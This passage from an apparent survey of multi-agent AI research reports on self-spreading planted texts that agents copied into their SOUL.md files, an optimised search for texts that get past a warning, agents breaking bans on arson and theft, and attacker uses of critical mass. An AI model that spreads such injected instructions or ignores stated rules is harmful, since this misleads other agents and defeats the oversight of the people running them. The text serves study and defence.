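At any time, about three in ten ordinary agents remember at least 40 per cent of their recent partners using the new letter. An agent that remembered a hundred interactions would almost never see such a high share, so a longer memory might raise the critical mass. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions, which may partly explain why a single committed agent could flip a group of 48, though that result rests on just three runs.

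### Three influencers and a tax

An experiment in *Project Sid* (2024) used a small group of persuaders to change a law. Its Minecraft world had 25 ordinary agents, three influencers who campaigned either for or against taxation, and an election manager. A constitution required the ordinary agents to put 20 per cent of their possessions into a community chest every tax season.

Each run lasted 20 minutes. After five minutes, the agents commented on the law. The election manager turned their comments into amendments, the ordinary agents voted, and the amended constitution applied to the second half of the run. Each half had five tax seasons.

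In the first half, agents paid about 20 per cent whichever side the influencers were on, but their comments and votes moved towards the influencers' position. In one run where the influencers opposed taxation, the amended law set a rate of 5 to 10 per cent, and average payments fell to 9 per cent. When the influencers supported taxation, payments rose.

Ahn and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, the influencers campaigned as before, but the constitution could not change. Payments stayed level, so the campaign seems to have affected payments only by changing the law. In the second, the agents lacked the parts of their harness that handled social awareness, goals and checks against reality. Payments rose after the vote even when the influencers opposed taxation. The researchers ran each combination four times.

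The first control separates what agents say from what they do, which is rare in studies of agent societies. However, the researchers report no runs without influencers, so it is unclear how far either campaign moved a group from the law it would have chosen anyway. The election manager may also have turned a slight leaning in the comments into a large amendment. And since the agents received both the new constitution and a signal when tax was due, they may simply have followed a new instruction.

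Only 3 of the 28 agents in the debate were influencers. Once they had influenced a single vote, the amended law changed the payments, so they did not have to change everyone's habits. In the museum, three agents might achieve more by arguing for a different deletion rule than by repeatedly telling a different legend.

### A warning, a task, a personality and a label

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested several ways to protect newcomers in their chain of paired agents. The planted texts were the four requests for action, such as creating a cryptocurrency advertisement.

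| Change to the agents' situation | Effect on the spread |
|---|---|
| A warning about self-spreading ideas | Stopped it almost completely |
| A coding task, with more to follow | Reduced it |
| A notice that the agent has joined a social network for agents | Reduced it substantially |
| A detailed personality, such as a pirate or a zen master | Gave no reliable protection |

The warning was a single paragraph that the researchers had not optimised. It described ideas that promote their own spread, and it advised agents to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on. Many warned agents went further and persuaded the sender to remove the text from its SOUL.md.

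The researchers then tried to defeat the warning with the same trial-and-error procedure that had produced the planted texts. Over 15 generations, they tested more than 150 new texts on warned agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond the first newcomer. One text disguised the advertisement as a test of whether files survive when the context is cleared, and even that one reached a first newcomer only about 5 per cent of the time.

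The warning probably worked because it describes explicit instructions to spread a text, and the planted texts needed such an instruction to spread. When a text played down the instruction, agents soon stopped passing it on. But the warning gives agents no clear reason to be suspicious of a legend they retell because they like it, or of talk about the number 613, since neither contains such an instruction.

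The warning could also suppress useful knowledge. Suppose a museum agent finds that the backup fails on Sundays, and asks a colleague to check it and tell the next shift. A warned agent might refuse because the message asks it to do something and pass it on. In the experiment, one warned agent turned down a message and then apologised in case it had been a genuine systems test. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report how often warned agents refused useful messages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

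Tasks helped mainly by distracting agents that already had the text. One agent decided to keep the advertisement, then noticed files from a half-finished book-tracking app and asked its partner about the next task. It never mentioned the request to spread the advertisement. The text was still in its files, so it might have resumed spreading it when it ran out of work. Distraction would presumably also stop agents from passing on a useful lesson. Having a task also doesn't always protect an agent, since some of the coding team's agents abandoned their tasks for the planted belief.

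The social network notice seems to have made agents more suspicious. One said it could not verify its partner's identity and refused to put an unchecked protocol in a permanent file. This suspicion may help explain why planted posts failed on the researchers' copy of Moltbook. But it could also lead agents to ignore a true report that came with the same notice.

A detailed personality did not make agents more careful. An agent with a pirate personality installed the requested software, copied the whole text into its SOUL.md and promised, in pirate speech, to offer it to the next agent. Agents with an almost empty SOUL.md were among the most susceptible.

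### Standing instructions that agents can rewrite

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that agents are much more susceptible when they can edit SOUL.md, because the harness loads that file at every session. By the next session, an agent has also lost the conversation that might have made it suspicious of what it copied into the file.

Staff could make SOUL.md read-only or approve each change themselves. How much this would help is unclear, because every agent in the chain could edit its own file. In the coding team, planted beliefs reached agents' memory files even though the agents had no tool for changing their system prompts. Locking SOUL.md would therefore block only one of the ways a narrative can persist.

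It would also prevent agents from repairing one another's instructions. In one case, an agent that had been warned persuaded another to drop a planted text it was carrying. The second agent then rewrote its SOUL.md with advice to consult others when unsure and to put scepticism before efficiency. An agent with these instructions is probably safer but slower.

Once many agents hold a text, resetting them one at a time may fail, because a reset agent can take it up again from the others. Warning enough of them could stop this. At the 55 per cent success rate for texts kept in SOUL.md, a holder that meets four newcomers produces 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 new holders on average. If a share w of the population has been warned and never takes up the text, the number of holders shrinks when

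2.2 × (1 − w) < 1

which means that w must be above about 55 per cent. The calculation assumes that agents meet at random. If the unwarned agents mostly talk to one another, the text can keep spreading among them.

### Rules that the software enforces

A warning works only if the model acts on it. Akkil and colleagues therefore recommend limits that do not depend on the model's cooperation.

In five simulated towns, agents saw bans on theft, violence and arson in the constitution, their system prompts and the tool descriptions. But the tools still worked, so an agent that ignored the bans could burn down a library. The software enforced other limits. For example, a vote cast anywhere but the town hall failed, whatever the agent wrote.

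Akkil and colleagues conclude that a stated rule is a soft constraint that can fail under pressure, and that software should check important conditions before carrying out an action. They base this partly on a proof by Wolf and colleagues (2024) that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt of limited length can bring it out.

The towns show that stated rules are unreliable, since agents running on some models often broke the bans. But Akkil and colleagues did not run a town in which the software blocked arson. The block would prevent fires, so such a run would be useful mainly for showing what a would-be arsonist does instead. It might turn to theft, or to lies, which are harder to block because they use the same messaging tools as honest conversation.

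Agents could also add articles to the constitution, and by the end of the runs they had added 32 in the Claude town, 15 in the mixed town and 12 in the Gemini town. Violations in the Gemini town still rose throughout the 15 days, so the number of articles is a poor measure of restraint. Akkil and colleagues did not check whether agents obeyed the articles they had passed.

Agents sometimes follow a stated rule without enforcement. Project Sid's agents paid their taxes although the researchers had deliberately left out guards and police. In the museum, a rule that agents already follow may not need enforcement either, but deletion is hard to undo, which is a reason to enforce the rule requiring approval for it. If the harness rejected any deletion without a recorded approval, no legend could lead agents to delete something unapproved. A legend could still lead the approving agents to refuse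 every request.

### Constitutions for groups of agents

Staff could also write a constitution for the whole group, or have a program search for one. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, using six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. For 40 turns, the agents gathered materials for two building projects on a grid of 36 squares. Every ten turns, the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least, so harming a rival could help an agent survive.

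The researchers scored each group by

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with a minimum of zero. Productivity is the share of the projects completed, survival is the share of agents still alive, and conflict is a measure of how often agents attacked or stole, all from 0 to 1. Four of the six agents always had to go, so the highest possible score was 0.6.

To find good rules, the researchers had a language model propose changes to a constitution and a program test each version in the game. The best versions became the basis for further changes. After 30 rounds, the researchers compared the best constitution with three others, running ten games with each.

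| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Actions spent on social contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and protect yourself | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The winning constitution had seven rules in a fixed order of priority. The first was to deposit any needed material immediately, and another let agents announce a find only if it contained at least two resources. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific rules coordinate a group better than broad principles, and that agents can rely on one another's predictable behaviour instead of messages.

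The first conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the search. The search developed its rules over repeated attempts at this game, while Claude had only one attempt. "Be helpful" also has to cover any situation, not just this game. The researchers write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they reproduce explains the game without the scoring formula and includes a statement that there is no explicit winner.

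The second conclusion depends on how much working time a message takes up. An agent could take only one action per turn, so it could not gather or deposit on a turn when it sent a message. Under the winning rules, agents spent 3.4 times as many of their actions on productive work as under "helpful, harmless and honest", and productivity was about three times as high. The extra working time alone could account for the gain. Silence might not help where messages take up almost no working time, as in the museum's log.

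A group that hardly communicates has little chance to develop a shared narrative. This would stop a harmful legend from spreading, but it would also stop a warning about the faulty script.

### What an attacker could do, and what uniformity costs

These methods work for whoever controls them. Ashery and colleagues warn that people could exploit critical mass for social control. On a site where one person can register many agents, that person could supply the required fifth of a small community without much difficulty. An attacker could also put a false rule in a locked file, where the agents could not remove it.

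The search for a good constitution works much like the procedure Papadopoulos and colleagues used to make their planted texts spread. In both, a model rewrites a text, a simulation scores it, and the best versions are kept, so they differ mainly in what the score rewards. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) runs such a search for two opposing groups, updating each group's constitution against the other's latest version. One of its settings rewards a constitution only for lowering the opponent's score.

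Even a well-meant narrative has a drawback if every agent shares it. Suppose two museum agents must both approve each deletion, and each wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both approve a bad request only 1 per cent of the time. If a shared narrative leads them to make exactly the same mistakes, the second approval adds no protection and the figure is 10 per cent.

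Variety may also help a population find better rules. Kumar and colleagues ran three searches with a single pool of constitutions, which reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. Two other searches used three separate pools that exchanged their best constitutions every five rounds, and these reached 0.530 and 0.577. With only five searches, the difference could be luck. A museum with several teams could similarly let each team develop its own rules and share only those that had worked.
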